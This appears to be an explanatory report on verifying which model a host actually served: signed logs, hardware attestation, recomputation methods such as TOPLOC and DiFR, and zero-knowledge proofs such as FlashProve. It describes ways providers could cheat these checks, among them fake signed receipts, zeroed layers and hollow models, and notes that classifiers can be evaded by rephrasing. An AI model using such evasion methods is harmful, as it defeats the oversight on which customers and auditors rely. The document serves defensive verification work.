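A provider can also write an accurate receipt and change it later. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a defence that works for any log of an AI system's decisions. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, and an independent witness periodically signs the latest hash. If the provider later edits or deletes an entry covered by a signed hash, the hashes no longer match. This would expose employees' bulk changes to records before an audit, provided the witness had signed a hash covering the originals.

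A signature wouldn't reveal that a record was false from the start. Abak says that whoever controls the signing key can produce a correctly signed false report, or leave events out. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) similarly calls server logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that writes the log also controls the system that could modify it. Guan's signatures have the same limit, since a dishonest company's signature proves only that the company signed.

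A false signed receipt is riskier for a provider than a vague product page, because the insurer can later show exactly what the provider claimed. But the insurer still needs other evidence that the claim was false. A host that runs a model at 4 bits can write "16-bit" in the precision field, add the hash of the 16-bit files it keeps on disk, and sign the result. The signature will be valid, and the insurer's software will accept the receipt.

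## Can trusted hardware or a repeated computation confirm what ran?

A customer can check a host's signed receipt in two ways without trusting the host. The processor can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, or someone with the model's weights can repeat the computation and compare the results. Both methods can expose a host that runs 4-bit weights but signs a receipt for 16-bit weights, a substitution that tests of the answers' text often miss. But they demand more of the host, which may have to buy particular chips, open its software to inspection or keep extra records.

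### Attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. Intel and AMD processors can run a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) inside one, and NVIDIA's newer AI chips extend the protection to the model's calculations. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running.

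Cai and colleagues, who recommended this approach after finding that text-based tests were easy to evade, describe how to build such a service. If the insurer used it, a request would go roughly like this:

1. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor measures the core of the operating system and its start-up settings by computing a hash of them.
2. A start-up program, which the measurement covers, checks the files on the disk, including the inference software.
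3. The inference software hashes the model's weights and checks that the hash is the right one for the model's name.
4. The software creates an encryption key inside the protected area. The processor signs a report that ties this key to the measurement.
5. The insurer's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement equals a published value. Only then does it encrypt the customer's question and send it.

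The AI chip produces a report of its own, which the insurer's software should check too.

In this design, the processor measures the software that checks the weights, rather than the weights themselves, so somebody has to read that software. Cai and colleagues therefore say that the inference program must be open source, although the weights can stay private. For a closed model, a constant hash shows that the model's name always refers to the same weights, but not that the developer evaluated those weights, unless the system card gives the same hash.

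### How much does the protection slow a model down?

Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With one request at a time, protection reduced output by 15%, from 117 tokens a second to 99. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to a commercial service, total output fell by only 3%, though the wait for the first token grew from 68 to 79 milliseconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model of that size and almost none for one with 70 billion parameters.

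The overhead of confidential computing depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports overheads of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. The protection barely slows the arithmetic, but it adds about 12 microseconds to every instruction that the main processor sends to the AI chip. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 instructions took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software sent the instructions together, the overhead fell to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they assumed that the protection is secure.

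### What do live services attest to?

According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are among the companies building production services on this hardware. Some smaller companies already sell attested inference, mainly to customers who want to keep their prompts private. *Is private inference real yet?*, an automated public review, checks four of these services every day. A copy from May 2026 listed 22 entries, only one of which had passed all its required automated checks. Several of the others were offline or no longer available, so failing the review isn't evidence of cheating.

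Some of the failures occurred despite a valid attestation, because an attestation identifies the software but someone still has to judge whether it is safe. At one service, RedPill, the review found models running on a development version of the operating system. The processor had measured this software correctly, but it let the operator log in remotely.

Customers of another service, NEAR AI, reach the models through a gateway. The gateway checked that the machines behind it were genuine protected machines, but it had no list of approved software, so a protected machine running some other program would also have passed. On 5 May, a client program that compared the model's name with the one requested found that a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached Qwen3.5-122B.

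The review relies on checking software that reads signed statements from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying the signatures. This is a serious weakness, because even a pass doesn't show that the statements are genuine.

### What can go wrong with the hardware?

With attestation, the customer trusts the chip maker instead of the host. The customer then depends on the maker's root keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

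Physical attacks are a particular problem because the host keeps the machine in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with a device costing under $1,000 and can extract the keys that sign Intel attestations. Someone with such a key can sign an attestation for a machine that has no protection.

The protection is also limited to certain chips. NVIDIA offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, but Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves some of Claude's traffic from TPUs, so it couldn't cover all of Claude's answers this way.

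An attestation describes only the machine that signed it. If a software vendor adds instructions to the burst-pipe question before it reaches that machine, or a gateway sends the question to a different machine, even a valid attestation from the host won't reveal it. The insurer's own software has to check the attestation and encrypt the question so that only the attested machine can read it. If a gateway checks the attestation instead, the insurer has to trust the gateway or ask for its attestation too.

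### Why do honest reruns disagree?

Someone who has the weights can instead repeat the computation on any suitable chip. A model generates text one token at a time, but a verifier already has the finished answer and can process all its tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often makes verification three to five times faster than generation.

Requiring a second run to reproduce the text exactly would often fail a provider that ran what it claimed, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4, 10,000, −10,000 and 4. The correct total is 8. Working from left to right, the computer rounds 4 + 10,000 to 10,000, subtracts 10,000 to get 0, and adds 4 to get 4. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 10,000 and the second to −10,000, so the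 total is 0.

AI chips keep more digits than this and usually make only tiny errors, but they do change the order of addition. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip adding up rows of four numbers. With only one row, the chip splits it into two pairs to use more of its hardware at once, but with four rows it adds the numbers in each row in order. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, so other people's traffic can affect the last digits of a calculation.

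These small differences can change the output when two possible next tokens are almost tied. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size changed about 0.3–0.6% of tokens in two Llama models. At a rate of 0.5%, a 200-token answer has about a 63% chance of containing at least one changed token, if the changes are independent.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concluded, in a passage quoted by Willison, that repeated runs of a prompt can give different answers mainly because the server's load changes, and with it the batch size. The usual explanation is the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel parts finish their work, but the lab pointed out that a chip gives bit-for-bit identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication. Karvonen and colleagues report that in the lab's experiment, the model Qwen3-235B answered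 one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, it produced only one distinct answer, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism*.

A verifier can therefore either allow for some rounding error or require the host to eliminate it. In both cases, it feeds the host's answer back into the model and checks each position, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

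### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host save a trace of the model's internal calculations. Before choosing a token, a model produces a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 in the smallest model tested. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations, because rounding disturbs large values least. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that gives each activation's value from its position in the list, which takes less space than storing the values and positions themselves. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes a token.

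The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. Each activation has an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For 16-bit calculations, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

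Honest runs on different chips and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Answers written by another model had at least 125. A hidden system prompt produced at least 67, even when it only told the model to praise tacos. The check classified every honest and altered run correctly, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing errors from these same experiments, which makes the result less impressive. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, so the check probably would not reliably detect a host using 8-bit weights.

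A host can also generate the answer with a small model, then run the large model over the finished text and record its activations. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the host then has no incentive to cheat, because it still has to run the large model. But they estimate that processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it, so the host could still save money.

### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' main method closes this loophole by checking how the host chose each token. Sampling software uses a seed, a number that determines all of its apparently random choices. If the host and the verifier share the seed, they can both compute the random number $g_i$ that the software assigns to each possible token $i$. The software picks the token with the highest value of $\ell_i+Tg_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token and $T$ is the temperature. If the host returned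 token $t$, the verifier calculates

$$\delta=\max_i(\ell_i+Tg_i)-(\ell_t+Tg_t).$$

The value of $\delta$ is zero when the verifier would have picked the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. It is usually small when rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and tends to be larger when the host used the wrong model or seed. The verifier caps extreme values, averages $\delta$ over many tokens, and flags the host if the average is higher than honest runs produce. The host stores only the text and the seed.

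The table gives detection scores (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested. The scores cover only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

| What the host changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier text | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
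| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from two kinds of chip, and the differences between them hid it. When the verifier used the same kind of chip and the same software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The verifier also has to decide which runs count as honest. Hugging Face's software for running models deviated so much on Qwen3-30B that Karvonen and colleagues compared it to an 8-bit cache and left it out of the main honest set. A customer might have included it, which would have loosened the threshold.

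A second version of DiFR compares activations, as TOPLOC does, but compresses them by multiplying them by a shared random matrix. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from four tokens. It needed under half a byte per token to detect the 8-bit cache equally well when the host and verifier used the same type of chip, and 30 bytes when they didn't. TOPLOC needed 0.75 and 54 bytes per token, respectively. This version of DiFR doesn't need a shared seed, but it can't check how the host picked its tokens.

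#### Five hosts of Llama

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 prompts each. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit model, as each company advertised.

Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra probably did so because they used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, so the difference is weak evidence about the quality of their weights.

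A dishonest host could pass this test by serving the right model only at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs a host that accepts seeds and discloses its sampling method. The verifier can then ask customers for answers they have already received and check a random selection. The host can't treat those requests differently, because it answered them before they were selected for checking. This is a big advantage over sending test questions, which a host may recognise.

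### What does deterministic serving cost?

If the host always added numbers in the same order, the verifier could require an exact match instead of using a threshold. Fixing the order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42 in one of Thinking Machines Lab's tests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a lower average slowdown of 34%, but still recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

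Making one customer's output deterministic can also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) added one request that needed deterministic output to a batch of ten that didn't. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and total throughput fell by 56%.

Newer designs are faster. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to the same size, which keeps the order of addition the same without special software for most operations. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the earlier deterministic method and 32.6 with theirs. *EigenAI* reports a slowdown of about 1.8% with its own software on Hopper chips. These figures come from different models and workloads, so they don't establish a single figure for the slowdown, but a host that hasn't tuned its software for determinism should probably expect a noticeable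 one.

Software advertised as deterministic doesn't always produce deterministic output. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. Three gave identical results throughout on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches on Gemma 3 4B. For a verifier, the most important test is whether processing a finished answer gives the same numbers as generating it token by token. On Gemma, the numbers matched at only 192 of 384 positions in the best configuration.

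Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed every comparison on seven models. It was slower than the standard modes and so far runs only on a single chip, so it can't run the largest models. Like Zhao and colleagues' system, it doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of hardware. A host with several kinds of chip would still need either a verifier that tolerates small differences or one that has a matching machine for each kind.

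### Which method suits which model?

For open-weight models, recomputation is usually the better choice. Anyone can download the weights, so the insurer could hire a testing company to check a sample of its host's answers without the host's permission. The insurer could start with questions at temperature zero, and if it wants to check real traffic, it could choose a host that supports seeds. Attestation is worth adding when the insurer also wants to hide its customers' questions from the host.

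With a closed model, an appointed auditor can use the same methods if the developer gives it access to the weights, the hidden prompts and the sampling software. The auditor could work on the developer's premises, where the weights would be easier to protect and the chips would match those that produced the responses. It should choose responses at random from records that the developer can no longer edit, and also accept signed receipts from customers in case the developer leaves some requests out. The auditor would have to read some private conversations, so the audit needs strict confidentiality rules. It could also confirm that the weights in use have the same hash as the ones the developer evaluated.

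Customers of a closed model can't repeat the computation because they don't have the weights. If no auditor can repeat it for them, attestation is the most practical check, but only if the developer uses supported chips, publishes its inference software and states the hash of the model it evaluated. Customers would still have to trust the developer's claim that it ran the evaluations on those weights. Without attestation, they would need a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't depend on the chip maker or reveal the weights.

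## Can a provider prove which model ran without revealing it?

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that shows a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond the proof itself. For a closed model, the statement is roughly "my committed weights produce this answer to this question".

A provider would use such proofs in four steps:

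1. It publishes a commitment, a value that binds it to particular weights without revealing them.
2. It runs a customer's request and returns the answer.
3. It computes a proof that the committed weights give that answer.
4. The customer, or anyone else who has the commitment, request, answer and proof, checks it on an ordinary computer.

The proof can pass through several companies before it reaches the insurer. A gateway could withhold the proof but couldn't forge one for an answer from a cheaper model. If a software vendor changed the insurer's question, the proof wouldn't match the original wording.

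### How can anyone check a calculation on secret numbers?

A plain hash of the weights would also bind the provider, but a customer without the file couldn't use it. In these systems, the provider instead encodes the weights, cuts them into pieces and hashes each piece. It then hashes the hashes together in pairs until a single value is left, which is the commitment. Later it can show that a piece belongs to the committed weights by supplying the few hashes that connect the piece to that value.

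The proof also has to be much quicker to check than the model is to run. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, recomputing the product by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr,$$

which takes about 50 million. A wrong $C$ almost never passes, because its errors would have to cancel for numbers that the provider couldn't predict.

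Proof systems extend this shortcut to a whole model by expressing its calculations as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the verifier tests an equation at a point chosen at random from $N$ points, a false equation passes with probability at most $d/N$. Song's design, FlashProve-Next, uses an $N$ of about $2^{192}$, which makes this probability negligible.

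In the example with the tables, the verifier sees $A$, which could be the secret weights. A zero-knowledge system avoids this by having the provider do the arithmetic and prove that it used the committed weights. The provider also uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals, but the verifier can still check the equations.

The random choices can come from a hash, so the verifier doesn't have to be online to supply them. The provider hashes everything it has fixed so far, including the answer, and the hash determines the choices. The provider can't choose the hash, but it can start again in private to try for a more favorable one.

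### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The prover processes only the parameters active for each token, about 17 billion.

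Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Storing or sending a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
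| Downloading the commitment | 6.5 MB |

(Press reports that give the proof's size as 19 MB have rounded it up.)

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. The only previous system that could do this for that model needed 14.3 hours. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says the gap between proving and running a model has historically been many orders of magnitude, but researchers have been closing it over the last two years.

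Proving every response would still take a lot of computing power and storage. A service with a million 1,024-token requests a day would need about 108 H100s running around the clock to produce the proofs, and the proofs would take up 19 terabytes a day. Pogorelec reports that proving took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model on ordinary serving software. Song adds that this comparison uses prefill, the stage in which a model processes text it already has. Generating text is slower than prefill, so the overhead relative to a full response is probably lower.

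The million-request service would also use up its commitment in 16 days, probably because each proof reveals a little of the encoded weights. Someone who collected enough of these revealed values could work out the weights, just as two points determine a straight line and more points determine a more complicated curve. FlashProve adds randomness that postpones this. *Sable* (2026), which describes a similar system without zero knowledge, estimates that its system would leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it recommends the proofs for auditing open-weight models.

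#### The integer version of the model

FlashProve doesn't prove the calculation that ordinary serving software performs. Models normally use floating-point numbers, and a proof of floating-point arithmetic would have to check the rounding after every operation. For a model the size of Qwen2.5-14B, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving one layer's main multiplications for a single token would take 33.87 hours in floating point. With integers, it measured 95.46 seconds, nearly 1,300 times faster.

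An integer version of a model multiplies its numbers by a fixed scale and rounds them. For example, software could store 0.37 as 37 and 1.52 as 152, multiply them to get 5,624, and record that the result is in ten-thousandths. A proof can check that product exactly. Integer sums also come out the same in any order, which removes the rounding differences that make honest reruns give different results. Some steps, such as exponentials, have no simple integer form, so FlashProve looks up their values in tables, as *Sable* explains.

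According to Song, the integer model in FlashProve's test came from 4-bit weights, and it generated text either by always taking the most probable token or by sampling with a fixed seed. A customer who pays for a 16-bit model would therefore want to know which weights the provider converted to integers and then committed to, because the name "Llama 4 Maverick" doesn't specify them.

#### How much of FlashProve has a computer checked?

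A proof system needs completeness (an honest provider's proof passes), soundness (a false claim almost never passes) and zero knowledge (the proof doesn't reveal the weights). FlashProve's developers proved that the protocol has all three in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Constantin reports that they did this partly because Claude had helped build the system and its choices can be hard to audit.

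They also wrote two programs that check proofs. The Lean program is slow but mathematically guaranteed to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The C++ program is for daily use, and it agreed with the Lean program on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper.

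The program that produces the proofs has no such guarantee. A bug in it shouldn't make the insurer accept a false claim, because the insurer relies on the checking program. But it could stop an honest provider from producing a proof, or leak some of the weights.

### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next is by Song, an independent researcher, and isn't Anthropic's successor to FlashProve, despite its name. Song considers FlashProve the most efficient system of its kind but objects mainly that its cost is high and that the integer model isn't the one providers serve. On a long answer, or when two tokens are nearly tied, the ordinary model and the integer model can choose different tokens. An honest provider that has sent the ordinary model's answer then can't prove it.

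That failure would also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden calculations. An attacker could send many carefully chosen requests and learn from the failures. Song calculates that even a failure rate of about one in a million would give the attacker a real advantage after about a million requests.

A provider could avoid both problems by sending its customers the integer model's answers, but it would have to replace its serving software and would probably lose some speed or quality. Song's objection is therefore strongest for a large provider that has spent years optimising its software.

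FlashProve-Next tries to prove the ordinary computation instead. The provider first commits to the deployed weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the permitted rounding error for each kind of operation. It records intermediate results while serving the request, then commits to that record. A hash of this second commitment and the visible answer selects random parts of the computation to check. For each part, the proof recomputes the step from its recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the permitted error. Since every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

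The permitted error has to be large enough for honest hardware to pass. In Song's calibration on five models, none of about 1.85 million blocks of honest computation failed. But in an earlier test that used a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of operation in one model exceeded the limit, by a factor of up to 31. Song fixed this by requiring higher precision for some intermediate sums. That change and a similar one at the model's final layer together reduced output speed by 1–3%.

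#### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, meaning that it falls outside the permitted error. (Song weights the fraction by cost, so large multiplications count for more.) One random check misses the bad part with probability $1-\sigma$, and $k$ independent checks all miss it with probability

$$(1-\sigma)^k.$$

If at least half the computation is bad, this is at most $0.5^k$. Ten checks would all miss about once in 1,000 times.

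Ten checks aren't enough, because the provider can retry in private. It can change a random number in its commitment, hash again and see which parts the new hash selects. After about 1,000 tries it would probably find a selection that misses everything bad. Song therefore allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the lifetime of the service, and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion:

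$$2^{64}\times 0.5^k\le 2^{-40}.$$

This gives $k=104$. Song reserves half of the permitted failure chance for other parts of the proof, so the limit for sampling becomes $2^{-41}$ and $k$ rises to 105.

The checks, 315 in total, come from three separate pools: the computation on the input, the computation on the generated text, and the choice of tokens. Without separate pools, a provider could exploit a long prompt. If a request has 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, generation is only about 5% of the computation, so the provider could use a cheap model to write the entire answer and leave the other 95% intact.

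The defaults tolerate just under half bad computation in each pool. A provider can choose a stricter threshold, at a price:

| Bad fraction covered by the guarantee | Checks per pool | Total checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 | 315 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 |
| 20% or more | 327 | 981 |
| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 |

Song warns that under the defaults, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still have its proofs accepted. The guarantee does not rule this out, but the sampling formula suggests that such a provider would almost certainly fail the checks. If 49% of the computation in one pool is bad, all 105 checks miss it about once in $2^{102}$ attempts. Smaller cheats are a more realistic danger. If 10% is bad, all the checks miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a computer can try that many hashes quickly. If 1% is bad, they all miss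 it more than a third of the time on the first try.

Fortunately, the cheats that save the most money usually affect most of the computation behind a response. If a host sends the burst-pipe question to a cheaper model, nearly all the computation for that answer is bad, even if the host does this to only one customer in 100. In Song's tests on a small model, substituting another model or using 4-bit weights made all the counted computation bad.

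But a provider could also design a cheat around the checks. Any weight multiplied by zero gives zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros as the layer's inputs and outputs, and pass a check on that multiplication. When Song skipped half of a model's layers this way, saving 38% of the work, the original method counted only 0.011% of the computation as bad. The revised method catches the trick by also examining the steps that feed into each selected step.

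A provider could still cheat in a related way, by setting the intermediate results for the earlier part of a text to zero above a certain layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while only about 4% counts as bad. Song calls this cheat exotic and excludes it from the guarantee. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers, so it's hard to say whether a provider would be tempted.

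#### Is it cheaper than FlashProve?

Checking a sample should cost less than proving everything, but Song's measurements don't yet show that it does.

| Model and number of checks | Time to prove one response | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 315 checks, first version | 3,878 seconds | 150 MB | 12 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 checks, newer version | 570 seconds | 8.4 MB | 10.8 seconds |
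| Qwen3-4B, 6 checks, newer version | 273 seconds | 8.4 MB | 7.2 seconds |

These models have about 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 4 Maverick. The first run took about 1,000 times as long as generating the response, and the second about 100 times. The two runs used different chips, so some of the improvement may come from hardware. The run on the larger model had only two checks per pool, so if half the computation in one pool were wrong, the checks would miss it a quarter of the time.

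The version with 153 checks needs fewer because an outsider, either the customer or an auditor, supplies the random seed. The outsider must save the provider's commitment before releasing the seed, so that the provider can't keep retrying until it gets a lucky selection. Song allows for $2^{30}$ attempts and a failure chance of $2^{-20}$, which requires 51 checks per pool and gives a weaker guarantee.

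Song's method requires the provider to adopt its sampling rule and compatible precision settings, so saying it works "without modifying native serving" slightly overstates how little has to change. The provider also has to record intermediate results, which reduced throughput by 1–13% in tests on Qwen3-4B. Customers can't choose their own sampling settings in the first version or receive log-probabilities.

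#### Which parts remain unproved?

Lean has checked much of the mathematics, including every entry in Song's table of sample counts and the argument covering repeated attempts. It hasn't checked whether the program that builds the actual proofs implements the protocol correctly. Song supports the rules for rounding errors with tests and written arguments rather than Lean proofs.

The newer version is faster, but it doesn't yet have a complete proof that it hides the weights, which is a serious omission in a system meant for closed models. It also uses much more memory than the first version. Its fast checking program can't yet handle a complete reply, so a slower Python program checks complete replies. Song hasn't demonstrated full proofs for closed models of 30 billion parameters or more, or calibrated the rounding limits on Google's or Amazon's chips.

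If these problems are solved, FlashProve-Next would have a big advantage for long-running services, because it keeps the encoded weights inside the proof, so its commitment doesn't expire after a certain number of requests. For now, FlashProve is much closer to being usable by a provider with a large model.

### Was the committed model the one that passed the safety tests?

A proof can show that an answer came from the model the developer committed to, but not that the developer tested that model. A developer could evaluate one model, commit to another and give a valid proof for every answer from the second. Song also cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a model that looks large but has many weights that do almost nothing. The provider's proofs are valid because the hollow model did produce the answers.

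Developers could close the gap between tests and answers by naming the commitment in the safety report:

1. The developer commits to the weights before testing begins.
2. The evaluator asks for a proof with each test answer and checks it against the commitment.
3. The safety report prints the commitment beside the scores.
4. The insurer checks the proof of its customer's answer against the same commitment.

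If both checks pass, the same committed weights produced the test answers and the customer's answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports scores under names that the API doesn't use, and a shared commitment would have linked those scores to the API's models.

The developer could also prove its own test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed proving a model's outputs over a whole test set and publishing the result as an attestation that anyone can check. With FlashProve, proving a thousand test answers of 1,024 tokens each would take only about 2.6 hours on one H100, and the developer would have to do it just once per test. But the proofs wouldn't show whether the developer had also run other tests and left out the bad results.

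A commitment that covers only the weights would not reflect other changes to the service. The developer might have tested the model with a different hidden prompt or without its safety classifiers. FlashProve-Next includes hidden prompts in its identifier, so changing a prompt changes the identifier. A developer that edits its prompt every week would have to publish a new identifier each time and explain which tests still apply. The first version does not cover separate classifiers, although a provider could make another commitment for them. The main model's identifier would therefore not have changed when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier.

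A FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests. A new commitment to the same weights would presumably have a different value, since it needs fresh random numbers. The developer would have to prove that the old and new commitments contain the same weights, or the safety report would name a commitment that customers no longer use. The evaluator should also test the integer version, because the proofs describe that version.

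### Would a proven answer be safe, and would providers offer one?

A proof can be valid even if the committed weights contain a backdoor or the model gives bad advice, because it only confirms that the model produced the answer. It also can't show that a document or search result the model used was true. A proof could, however, have exposed some versions of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because the original committed weights generally wouldn't reproduce an answer changed by steering vectors. The provider could still hide the safeguard by including it in the committed configuration from the start.

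It isn't clear whether providers will adopt these proofs. According to Constantin, Anthropic called its release "intermediate progress", and the test used Meta's model, not Claude. Anthropic suggests that customers of routing services, outside evaluators and regulators could use such proofs, but a provider has to pay for the computing whether or not anyone checks the results.

Providers could reduce the added computation by proving only a random sample of responses. At FlashProve's reported overhead, proving one response in 100 would add 72–94% to the prefill computation, and proving one in 1,000 would add 7–9%. As with recomputation, the customer or an auditor should choose which responses to prove only after receiving them. The host couldn't produce a proof for a substituted answer, so requesting proofs for 29 randomly chosen responses would usually catch a host that substitutes another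 model on 10% of requests. The host would have to keep each request and answer until the deadline for challenges, so customers would have to let it store their conversations for longer.

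## Why do providers keep the serving path secret, and can auditors work around it?

Signed receipts, hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs all need the provider's cooperation, and providers have several reasons to refuse. Some are good, but each applies to only part of the serving path. For example, a reason to hide a router's scoring formula doesn't necessarily justify hiding the name of the model it picked.

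### What does each reason justify?

Serving software can be a valuable trade secret. In June 2026, Anthropic defended its restrictions on Fable 5 by telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that America and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. A company that has found a faster way to batch requests, or a cheaper way to choose between a large model and a small one, would lose some of its advantage by publishing the method. The insurer needs to know which model answered its customer, and at what precision and effort, but it doesn't need the method.

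Disclosure is harder to justify for products with a built-in router, because a competitor could send thousands of prompts, record which model answered each one, and train an imitation of the router. But Amazon's router returns the name of the model it chose, so at least one large company accepts this risk. Competitors can also often identify a model from its answers for less than a dollar, so hiding the name mostly affects customers who don't run such tests.

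Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Neither reason applies well to the name of the model snapshot that produced an answer.

Hosts also compete on price, and a customer who learns that a host runs a model at 4-bit precision can guess how much the host is saving and ask for a discount. Hosts can reasonably keep their costs and discounts private, and Schmalbach would leave pricing rules out of the logs that ordinary developers see. But precision also describes the product. Customers expect a petrol station to show the octane rating on the pump, even though it doesn't have to say what it paid for the fuel. Together AI publishes the number format of each model it serves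 and still competes with hosts that don't.

Security justifies more secrecy than price competition does. Someone who knows a classifier's threshold, or which phrase triggered it, can rewrite a harmful request to get past it. Even a notice that a safeguard intervened helps an attacker, who can keep rephrasing until the notice disappears, but ordinary refusals already reveal the same information. Schmalbach's compromise is to name a broad category of safeguard, such as "sensitive-data masking", without explaining how to avoid it. A classifier's version number also seems safe to publish. It reveals that something has changed, but an attacker can already find that out by resending old prompts.

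Distillation is the best argument for withholding log-probabilities and raw reasoning. A copier who sees only text learns which token the model picked, whereas log-probabilities also show how the model rated the alternatives. Unfortunately, the cheapest way to monitor a service for changes depends on the same numbers. A provider could give them to a vetted auditor in quantities too small to train a copy. The model's name, its precision and the fallback record are much less useful to a copier. (A fallback notice might help him discard answers from the weaker model, but Anthropic shows these notices anyway.)

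Providers need to move traffic quickly during an outage, but they can do this without secrecy because recording the change afterwards doesn't slow it down. The provider can hide the order in which its data centres take over from each other, since an attacker could use that to plan another outage. It can also report a "capacity fallback" without naming the company that failed. Some customers also need to set limits beforehand. Schmalbach suggests that regulated customers may want to prohibit fallback to unapproved models, while ordinary users don't need to approve every capacity decision.

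Finally, a gateway may have promised its suppliers confidentiality. That can justify hiding the contract's terms, and perhaps even hiding a host's name from casual users. The gateway could still give each host a stable label, such as "Host 7", so the insurer can see when its host changes and an auditor can look up the name. Confidentiality is a bad reason to hide which model answered, because the model is what the gateway advertises.

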